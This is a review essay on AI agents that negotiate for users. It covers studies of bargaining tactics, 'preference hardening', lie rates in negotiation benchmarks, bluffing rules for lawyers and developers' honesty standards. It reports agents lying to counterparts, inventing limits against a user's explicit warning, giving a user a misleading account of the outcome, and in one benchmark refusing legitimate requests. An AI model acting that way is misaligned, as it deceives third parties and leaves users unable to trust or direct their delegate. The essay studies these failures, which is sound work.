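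### Tough offers and patient agents

Delegates that avoid these leaks still need a way to get a good price. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model that got the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals opened with tough offers and then conceded in measured steps. Models that conceded quickly when buying revealed what they were willing to pay, got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

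Shading always loses some sales in the sealed-offer game, but these agents had up to ten rounds, so a delegate could start far from its limit and still concede in time. The finding is a correlation across only five models, and a model that paces its concessions well may have other strengths too.

*Used Car Salesbots?* gave agents up to six rounds of the split-the-difference game, with messages. In some negotiations, only one side knew the other's limit. With all five models tested, this side got less than half of the gains, although in theory it should have got most of them. For example, when two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents negotiated and only the seller knew the other's limit, the seller got 29% of the gains and the buyer got 70%.

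The uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit about two thirds of the time. The informed agents made milder opening offers and conceded more. They also made misleading claims about their own limits, but this didn't get them a better price. The buyer always valued the item more than the seller did, so a deal was always worthwhile, and nearly every pair made one. Such soft bargaining might look different where a deal could be impossible.

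Training can make a model a tougher negotiator but also less honest. The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, only to maximise its own profit. When it was the buyer and knew the seller's limit, the trained model moved the price in its favour by 45% of the gap between their limits, and its honesty ratings fell. One version trained as a seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so its untrained counterparts bought at a loss. A developer could therefore produce a delegate that misleads people without rewarding it for lying.

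*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on supply contracts. Only the buyer knows how much demand to expect. A buyer that expects strong demand has a reason to pretend it expects weak demand, because the seller may then settle for less. In 9,840 negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95% of the possible gains before counting the cost of delay. But they took three rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 that theory predicts. If delay is costly, the extra time would use up 21–34% of the possible gains. The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

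Urgency also signals how much a user needs a deal, and a user can understate it in the agent's instructions. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay, and showed both agents both numbers. The discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the two sides' shares that the experiment's design could explain. A firm in a hurry may get better terms by giving its agent a higher discount factor than its own, though the firm still loses just as much from any delay. The best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

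This effect is much larger than any Anthropic found from aggressive instructions. A likely reason is that "negotiate hard" mostly changes an agent's manner, whereas a discount factor changes which offers it should accept. The 90% depends on how widely the researchers varied patience, so it would be lower if everyone in the market were about equally patient.

### When both agents are honest

A sale can fail even if neither delegate distorts anything. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a certain share of what the item is worth to the buyer, and a buyer's agent that insists on at least a certain share. Each agent applies its rule to its own estimate of that worth, so they may not agree on a price.

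Suppose both rules set the buyer's share at 30%. Leo's agent estimates that the bicycle is worth $100 to Mara, so it asks for $70. Mara's agent estimates $90, so it will pay no more than $63. The sale fails, although Leo would have taken $30. If the estimates were swapped, Leo's agent would ask for $63, Mara's would pay up to $70, and the sale would go through.

Proof that Leo's agent followed its rule doesn't help, because the agents disagree about the value, not the rule. Xie suggests that shared benchmarks could help in cases like this. Recent prices for the same bicycle might bring the two estimates closer, but they are weak evidence of how much Mara in particular wants it. Leo's agent still can't tell whether her agent's $90 is an honest estimate or a damped one.

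## Agents that turn wishes into fixed demands

Preference hardening turns a user's wish into a requirement. It changes the kind of claim being made, whereas Leo's and Mara's agents disagreed about a number. In one negotiation that Pan and colleagues ran, a user called a goal "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against making up a tougher limit. The agent then told its counterpart that the target was "non-negotiable".

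The study, from October 2026, measured how often agents do this with and without a user to talk to.

### The same games with and without a user

The agents played seven games. In five, they negotiated over a single sum of money, such as the price of a bicycle or the division of $100. In the other two, CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, they divided several kinds of goods, so a trade could benefit both sides. Each of eight models played each game 100 times in each of two conditions, for a total of 11,200 runs. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.7 Plus, Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

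In the condition without a user, each agent had its side's private information in its instructions. For example, the bicycle buyer's agent had a budget of $720 that could go up to $750. In the other condition, one agent had to get this information from a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. That agent talked with the user before the first offer and could consult the user again during the negotiation, while the other agent still worked from written instructions. Both agents ran on the same model.

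The researchers told the simulated users never to turn a soft target into a strict limit, so if a wish reached the other side as a requirement, the agent had probably changed it.

### How the researchers detected hardening

An agent hardens a preference when it presents its user's soft preference, fallback or conditional willingness as an absolute limit, an impossibility or something it has no authority to change. The bicycle buyer's agent would be hardening if it said "$720 is our absolute maximum", but not if it said "we'd like to stay near $720".

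Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for such changes by comparing the user's wording with the agent's messages to the other side. To check its results, one researcher labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand. For whole negotiations, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.94 out of 1. That is a good score, but the sample is small, and eight correct detections and one error would be enough to produce it.

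Pan and colleagues report hardening separately from misaligned behaviour, such as giving the user a false report or inventing a deadline, because hardening can be a legitimate bargaining tactic. This seems reasonable when the user would approve of a bluff. But in the run where the user had warned against a tougher limit, the agent disobeyed its user, whether or not bluffing a counterpart is acceptable.

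### What changed when the user was there

Hardening occurred in 2.92% of runs without a user and 17.35% of runs with one. Agents with a user also opened more aggressively in some games and conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. Payouts for the side with the user rose by 13.7% on average.

Two further conditions help separate the effect of what users say from the effect of their presence. A passive user copies the private information into an opening message, answers every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and approves any deal. An opening-only user talks normally before the first offer and is passive after that.

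| Condition | Change in payout | Agent misbehaves towards its user | Agent misbehaves towards the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active user | +13.7% | 14.3% of runs | 5.5% of runs |
| Opening-only user | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive user | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |

The gain in payout disappears when the user is passive, but an opening conversation restores about half of it. In a follow-up test on four models, letting the agent read the private information directly made almost no difference to the gain. The user's advice therefore seems to matter most, and the user in these tests was a capable language model. When the researchers varied that model in the $100 game, payouts rose by 25% with GPT-5.6 Terra's advice but only 11% with Claude Sonnet 5's. Human users could easily give better or worse advice than either.

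Pan and colleagues conclude that the user's presence alone causes much of the misaligned behaviour. The last column supports this only modestly, since adding a passive user raised the rate from 2.6% to 3.7%. The column before it is no test of the claim, because an agent without a user has nobody on its own side to mislead. The models also differed widely. With an active user, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards one side or the other in 53% of runs, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

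The payout gain varied by game. It was 36% in a simple sale and 26% in the division of $100, where the side with a user gained largely at the other's expense. In CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, the changes were +1.0% and −0.7%, neither clearly different from zero. Pan and colleagues point out that doing well in these two games also depends on finding trades that help both sides.

One CaSiNo run between two GPT-5.6 Luna agents shows the kind of trade a tough negotiator can miss. The agents played two campers dividing food, water and firewood, and only the first camper had a user. The first camper valued a package of food at 4 points and a package of water at 3, and the second valued them the other way round. They settled on a deal worth 21 points to the first and 16 to the second. Each would have gained another point if the first had swapped a package of water for one of food, but neither agent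 proposed this. An agent that called its water essential would have ruled out the swap, unless it was only pretending to want water so that it could trade it for something better.

### Whether hardening paid

Runs with hardening had only slightly better payouts. The median correlation between hardening and payout within a model was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For opening offers, it was 0.39.

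Hardening cannot explain much of the 13.7% rise in payouts. It appeared in about 14% more of the runs, so to produce the rise, each of those runs would have had to gain about 95 points. The best average payout that either side achieved in the game was roughly 100 points.

Hardening could still help in the runs where it occurs. If 17% of runs contain hardening, a correlation of 0.08 means that their average payoff was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than that of the other runs. This advantage is small, but a user might welcome it.

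A larger problem is that the agents, not the researchers, chose when to call a target fixed, and an agent may do this mostly when the negotiation is going badly. The researchers did decide which runs had a user, so they can attribute the overall changes to the user.

Suppose an agent negotiates with 100 easy counterparts, who would each normally give it $60, and 100 tough ones, who would each give it $40. Whenever it calls its target fixed, it gets $5 more. It does this with 10 of the easy counterparts and 25 of the tough ones, or in 17.5% of its negotiations, which is close to the rate in the study.

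| | Easy counterparts | Tough counterparts | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hardens | 10 runs at $65 | 25 runs at $45 | $50.71 |
| Agent doesn't harden | 90 runs at $60 | 75 runs at $40 | $50.91 |

The tactic works every time, yet the runs that contain it have a slightly lower average payout. The bias could also go the other way if an ambitious user gave advice that both raised the payout and prompted the agent to use the tactic, which would make a useless tactic look profitable. Project Deal had a similar weakness, because users chose whether their agents would bargain aggressively. A better test would randomly assign some agents to call a target fixed and others to call it a target.

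### When a fixed position pays

An old argument suggests that turning wishes into fixed demands should get users better deals. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer, and nobody else would pay more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can do no better than accept about $16,000.

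The bet works because it is real and the seller can check it. Schelling observed that an agent can serve the same purpose if its instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. The tactic is risky when both sides use it. If the bicycle buyer commits to paying no more than $660 and the seller to taking no less than $740, they can't make a deal that both would have wanted.

Calling a target non-negotiable doesn't commit an agent to it, since the agent can accept less on the next turn. The claim can still work if the counterpart doesn't test it. In one of Pan and colleagues' runs, two agents were dividing $100 for their users. The first asked for $43 and called this its final ask, although its user had told it to fall back on $41 if the other side firmly refused. The second agent's user had told it to offer $42 before agreeing to $43. It accepted $43 immediately, without making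 the offer that would have tested the first agent's claim, then told its user that the other side had "held firm".

### How other tests count false claims

A false "absolute maximum" from the bicycle buyer's agent could be a tactic in the other study, but Zhu and colleagues would count it as a lie. In PieArena, their February 2026 test of negotiating agents, GPT-5 read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions. It counted false claims about an agent's own limits or alternatives as lies, along with invented facts, approvals and rules. It did not count vague remarks such as "budget is tight".

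Twelve of the 13 models in PieArena lied more often when they were haggling over a single price than when they were negotiating several issues. These are some of the rates without any extra planning software:

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, one issue | Lies per 100 messages, several issues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 23 |
| o4-mini | 47 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 20 |
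| Grok 4 | 21 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 48 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent arguing about one price has to rely on claims that nobody can check, such as its costs, a deadline or a rival quote. This is plausible, but differences between the scenarios could also explain part of the result. All the single-issue results come from a homeowner and a contractor haggling over a job, while the multi-issue results come from a job offer and a licensing deal. The pattern also depends on how the agent works. With software that helped it track the other side's preferences and plan ahead, GPT-5 told 13 lies per 100 messages when negotiating a single price and 29 when negotiating several issues.

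In the multi-issue deals, agents that lied more than their opponents got slightly better results. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between their lie rates was associated with a share of the joint gains about 1.9 percentage points larger. As with hardening, the agents chose when to lie, so the lies may not have caused the better results.

Small differences between models mean little here, because deciding what counts as a lie is hard. Eight language models that judged the same transcripts agreed only modestly with one another. GPT-5's counts came closest to those of two human annotators, with a correlation of 0.76.

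An invented outside offer can also make a position look fixed. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house for which the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The model o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 5%, compared with 3% for people in the same scenario. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini did so less often. Each model bargained only 100 times, so the gap between models and people could be due to chance. The models invented alternatives more often when the researchers removed the description of the house and the prices of similar houses nearby.

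These models made poor use of true information about how much they needed a deal. Shah and colleagues told some sellers that their house was in high demand and others that they had to sell during a recession. With three of the four models, the median price was the same in both cases. With o4-mini, the sellers who had to sell got $235,000, while those whose house was in high demand got $226,300.

The newest models in these two tests date from late 2025. Pan and colleagues used more recent ones, but none of the three studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

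### Why talking to a user might harden demands

Human representatives also change their behaviour when they have to answer to someone. Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and Scott Britton reported in 1979 that negotiators bargained more contentiously when the people they represented could watch them, and that the two sides earned less in total. In 1984 Orly Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found that accountability reduced joint gains when negotiators expected no further dealings, but increased joint gains when they expected to cooperate later. Hillie Aaldering, Alfred Zerres and Wolfgang Steinel found in 2020 that a group's norms can make it easier for its representative to bargain unethically.

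Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the habit of looking tough for an audience. However, the simulated users saw only the final terms and what their agents told them, not the messages in which the agents looked tough. An agent might still harden its demands to get a result its user will approve, but that wouldn't be a response to being watched.

Another possible explanation is that users give agents targets to turn into fixed demands. In the $100 game, an agent without a user was told only that more money was better, so it had no target to treat as a limit. A user who says "try for $60, but be flexible" gives the agent a target. The instruction that kept simulated users from setting false limits may also have encouraged them to talk about soft targets, as the user with the "strong target" did.

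Longer negotiations explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one. If the chance of hardening per offer were the same as without a user, the extra offers would raise the rate from 2.9% to about 5%, far short of the observed 17%.

The user's advice could also cause the hardening directly. A user may recommend a strong opening and slow concessions but add that everything is negotiable, and the agent may follow the first part and ignore the second. This would fit the payout results, since payouts rose only when users gave advice. If the useful part of the advice was where to open, it would also explain why hardening had so little effect on payouts.

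Passive users could help test these explanations, because they pass on the private information word for word, without suggesting targets of their own or giving advice. If their agents hardened demands nearly as often as active users' agents did, the likelier cause would be having someone to answer to. If the rate fell back towards 3%, the likelier cause would be something active users say. Pan and colleagues report payouts and misaligned behaviour for passive users, but not how often these users' agents hardened a demand.

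## What lawyers and AI developers allow a representative to say

American lawyers may usually present a client's target as a fixed minimum, as the agents that hardened preferences did. Nearly every state has adopted some version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. But according to an official comment, negotiators by convention ordinarily don't take certain claims as statements of material fact. Examples include estimates of an item's price or value and claims about what settlement a party intends to accept.

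Suppose Mara is selling an old canoe. She would accept $40, nobody else has made an offer, and she will be glad to see it go. A lawyer acting for her could tell a buyer any of these things, all of them false:

| Statement | Under Rule 4.1 |
|---|---|
| "My client cares a great deal about this." | Usually permissible, as a vague claim about how much she values the canoe |
| "My client will not go below 50." | Usually permissible, as a claim about what she intends to accept |
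| "My client has another offer." | A violation if the offer would matter to the buyer |

The comment mentions value but not caring, so the first row is an inference. The claim in that row would also stop being safe if the lawyer backed it with an invented reason, such as that the canoe had belonged to Mara's late father. The association's ethics committee confirmed the second row in 2006, using the example of a plaintiff who insists on $200 but would take $150. For the third row, the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 1952 that a tenant could sue a landlord who had pushed up the rent by inventing a rival offer.

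### The argument over bluffing

Critics object that the permitted lie can do the same damage as the forbidden one. A buyer may pay $10 more than necessary if they believe either that Mara won't go below $50 or that someone else has offered $50. Intentions may also count as facts. The English judge Lord Justice Bowen remarked in 1885 that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. The law professor Gerald Wetlaufer argued in 1990 that such bluffs are lies and that most of the excuses lawyers make for them fail.

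James J. White, another law professor, gave the best-known defence in 1980. He thought misleading the other side about your real settling point was essential to negotiating. A buyer who knows that sellers do this will treat "not below $50" as an opening position and test it with an offer of $42. White also pointed out that lawyers negotiate in private, so a ban on misleading statements would be hard to enforce.

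This defence suits two experienced lawyers better than a delegate talking to a stranger about a canoe, because the stranger may not know the convention. Rules are also easier to enforce on delegates, because a developer can compare a delegate's messages with its user's instructions, as researchers did when measuring preference hardening.

What a lawyer may say also depends on who is listening. In 1993 the ethics committee said that a lawyer may refuse to tell a judge the client's limit but may not lie about it. In 2006 it declined to require lawyers to be more truthful with mediators than with opponents. A neutral model that hears both sides in confidence is more like a mediator than a judge, so the lawyers' convention would let delegates bluff to it.

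### What a representative owes its own side

A representative can also breach a duty by saying something true. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) summarises the law on people who act for others. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority the principal has given, obey lawful instructions and keep the principal's confidences.

If Mara's representative tells the buyer that she would take $40, the statement is honest but probably costs her money. Without her permission, it also reveals something she told the representative in confidence. The same is true of telling a seller that she has wanted this exact canoe for years. Whether a claim about intensity is true is therefore a separate question from whether the user has agreed to reveal it.

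These duties don't require exaggeration. An agent only has to follow lawful instructions, so refusing to invent a rival offer isn't disobedience. Staying silent about Mara's feelings usually complies with Rule 4.1 too, since lawyers have no general duty to volunteer facts to the other side.

These rules were written for human representatives. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. If courts keep to that view, a user could face legal trouble over an offer their delegate invented, even if they never asked for it.

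### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a stricter standard than Rule 4.1. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party, "but without representing their interests". It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat agents that show ill intent with suspicion.

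The general rule is that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This rules out even white lies, such as pretending to love a gift. Claude may still withhold information. It could say that Mara is asking $50 and decline to discuss her minimum, but it should not invent a minimum or a rival buyer.

Anthropic's definitions seem to rule out bluffing about a user's minimum, even if negotiators expect it. Anthropic exempts "performative" assertions, which both speakers know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. It also defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A defender of bluffing could argue that if every negotiator knows "not below 50" may be a bluff, both sides have accepted the performance. But Anthropic's examples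 are persuasive essays, brainstorming and role play that a user has requested, and a buyer who sincerely asks for Mara's minimum hasn't requested anything similar.

Mara could still bluff. The honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, so if she asks for help with a message of her own, Claude has to judge the request by the harm it might do. She could also tell her delegate that her minimum is $50, and it would repeat that in good faith, but she would run the same risk of losing the sale as with the bicycle.

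OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under honesty and transparency, OpenAI says a model should tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Care, another of the values, includes considering the people the model's work affects and respecting social and professional norms.

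By themselves, these values conflict over Mara's $50. A delegate that says $50 is her minimum when it knows she would take $40 isn't being truthful. Yet lawyers' professional norms permit the bluff, and Mara may well want it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Bluffing about a minimum is a difficult case because honest, experienced people disagree about it.

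### Asking law firms for advice

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the story, says the company wanted to know how lawyers push for their clients while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. It explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

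The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Lawyers' rules are less helpful on fair outcomes than on honest statements. A 1980 draft of the Model Rules would have required lawyers to be fair to the other participants in a negotiation, but the final version dropped that requirement. A lawyer can therefore accept a very lopsided deal if they have told no lies.

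Anthropic's book market shows why a signed mandate might matter. According to Colliander, the company told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everybody got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. 凤凰网 reports that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their own readers had ranked lower, so that nobody would be left without one. A human agent would need the client's consent to sacrifice the client's interests this way, and a mandate could record that consent.

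Colliander notes that the researchers behind the market also compared AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents might need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. An agent that had learned its reader's tastes from a five-minute chat could easily fail that test.

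### How researchers measure loyalty

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents PrincipalBench, a set of 75 tasks in which agents represent a user in conversation with someone else. In one task, a woman selling a car has told her agent not to reveal her minimum price or that she is motivated to sell. The agent fails if it says she is "pretty motivated", even if it never names a price. Li and Shi call this failure "posture". In other tasks, the user makes only reasonable requests, such as asking for a summary of their own notes, so that an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

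Thirteen models attempted 36 of the tasks, each under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of runs, but GPT-5 failed in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The models with high failure rates mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests and seldom by giving away secrets. A prompt with seven loyalty rules did not fix this, and in one set of runs it raised GPT-5-mini's failure rate from 44% to 76%.

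Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* measures how good a deal the agent gets and how carefully it acts. In half of the test, the agent schedules a meeting using numbers from 0 to 1 that show how much its user likes each time slot. In the other half, it buys a product for a user who has a secret maximum price.

The four models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, closed almost every purchase but gave away nearly all of the possible savings. GPT-4.1 negotiated carelessly in 95% of purchases. The other three usually followed a sound process but still got a poor price. In more than half of the scheduling tasks, the models followed a sound process and got a good outcome. Telling GPT-5.4 to push hard for its user's interests raised its outcome score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchases.

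*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which turns duties from the Restatement into automatic checks. It puts agents in 252 situations, such as refund disputes and rental deposits, and varies the other side's tactics to make 1,764 scenarios. A scenario counts as a success only if the agent reaches the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Success rates for seventeen open-weight models ranged from 6% to 75%. The models breached at least one of these duties in 48% of the agreements they reached.

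Liu treats revealing a user's eagerness to settle as a breach of confidentiality, and the simulated counterpart exploits the disclosure. Suppose a user would accept a refund of $100, and a careful agent could get $160. If the agent reveals that the user is eager, the counterpart will offer at most $130. This penalty is deliberately harsh, since current models often fail to exploit the information they have.

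None of these benchmarks tests whether a delegate reports intensity faithfully. PrincipalBench and SovereignNegotiation-Bench penalise an agent for truthfully revealing eagerness but not for falsely claiming indifference. PrincipalBench's six types of failure don't include false claims to the other side. Liu has a method for judging such claims but does not use it in the scores.

Microsoft's scheduling agents come closest, because they have exact information about how much better one slot is than another. But the test never scores what they communicate about this. It also gives the other side the reverse of the user's preferences, so whatever one side gains the other loses, and honestly sharing how strong their preferences are could never help both.

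A better test could give the same delegate two users who differ only in how much they care about the August week. One would give up $100 for it and the other $10. If readers of the delegate's messages couldn't tell the users apart because it called the week "essential" both times, its claims about intensity would be uninformative.

### Three policies for a delegate

One policy is to report intensity faithfully. The best argument for it is that other people can't take a user's wishes into account without knowing how strong they are. Mara and Tom could both gain by trading the week against the roof bill, but only if their delegates discovered that their priorities differed. Faithful reports also let a group help whoever cares most. But a counterpart may use the information to charge more, as a seller would if Mara's delegate admitted how much she wanted a bicycle. Because the user would pay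 the higher price, it seems wrong for a delegate to reveal this information without asking the user first.

Another approach is zealous advocacy within the limits of honesty. Under the preamble to the Model Rules, a lawyer who negotiates should similarly seek a result that benefits the client but is consistent with honest dealing. The delegate may put the user's case well, hold firm and keep secrets, but may not invent anything. People who hire a representative generally want someone on their side, and the other party can have a representative too. A delegate known for honesty is also more likely to be believed when it truthfully says that the user has no alternative.

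A delegate can mislead by telling only part of the truth. Mara's delegate could say that she has been looking forward to the second week of August since January, and leave out that she would be nearly as happy with the third. Anthropic lists selective emphasis and misleading implication among the ways of misleading a user. If the same standard applies to what a delegate tells the other side in a negotiation, much ordinary advocacy may violate it.

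Honesty may also make a representative worse at bargaining. Li and Shi point to two releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Anthropic trained version 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Removing it from version 4.8 restored honesty but left the model easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Li and Shi take this as evidence of a basic trade-off, but two releases can't show that, because a different way of teaching the same skills might not have encouraged dishonesty.

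The most cautious policy is to stay silent about intensity unless the procedure requires it. This protects the user's secrets without deceiving anyone, and it suits a delegate that has only a rough idea of what its user wants. When haggling over a canoe, the delegate would discuss prices but not how much its user wants the canoe. In a system with a fixed budget of votes or bids, it would put more of them toward what its user cares about more, because the rules are designed to use that information.

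However, Mara and Tom would miss out on their trade if their delegates stayed silent and nobody asked about priorities. Silence can also reveal how much a user cares. If a buyer's delegate says "she can easily do without it" whenever that is true and otherwise says nothing, the seller will soon learn that silence means she can't easily do without it, so the delegate has to be silent for indifferent users as well. Honest answers aren't necessarily safe when a procedure asks for numbers, either, because a rule that simply adds up ratings rewards exaggeration.

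### One policy for millions of delegates

A lawyer decides what to say for one client at a time, whereas a developer's policy can govern both sides of a negotiation and millions of other conversations. Anthropic argues that Claude should be honest partly because it talks to so many people. This puts it in "an unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

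Suppose 1,000 lawyers have 100 clients each, and 30 of each lawyer's clients care strongly about their case. If every lawyer is honest, "my client cares a great deal" is always true. If one lawyer starts saying it for all 100 clients, it is still true 99.8% of the time, and that lawyer's clients benefit from the other lawyers' honesty. If one developer's model represents all 100,000 people and says it for everyone, it is true only 30% of the time. Listeners then learn nothing from it, so the 30,000 users who do care strongly can no longer convey that.

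A developer whose model represents both parties is also in a different position from a lawyer, who chooses only one side's conduct. The developer chooses whether both delegates are honest or both exaggerate. In the dispute over the sauna and the jetty, each delegate could gain by exaggerating alone, but both users lost when both delegates did it, so both would prefer honesty.

This argument is weaker when the other side uses a different model. An honest policy can then leave the developer's users worse off against delegates that bluff, and the other side may not know which model it is facing. Rules shared by several developers would reduce the problem. The Model Rules do something similar for lawyers, who can't invent rival offers but know that their opponents can't either.

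Scale also raises the question of who should set the norms for delegates. A client who dislikes a lawyer's style can usually find another lawyer, but a few companies write the norms for most delegates. OpenAI said in March 2026 that if its models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order of priority. A critique in Lawfare argues that by using the word "constitution", Anthropic lends public authority to a corporate product over which it keeps the final say and whose consequences for users remain unclear.

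These objections are stronger against a developer that decides how hard every user should bargain than against one that forbids its models to lie. Users can reasonably choose whether to reveal how strongly they feel, because that choice mostly affects them. A false claim also affects the buyer of the canoe, who had no part in choosing Mara's delegate or its rules.
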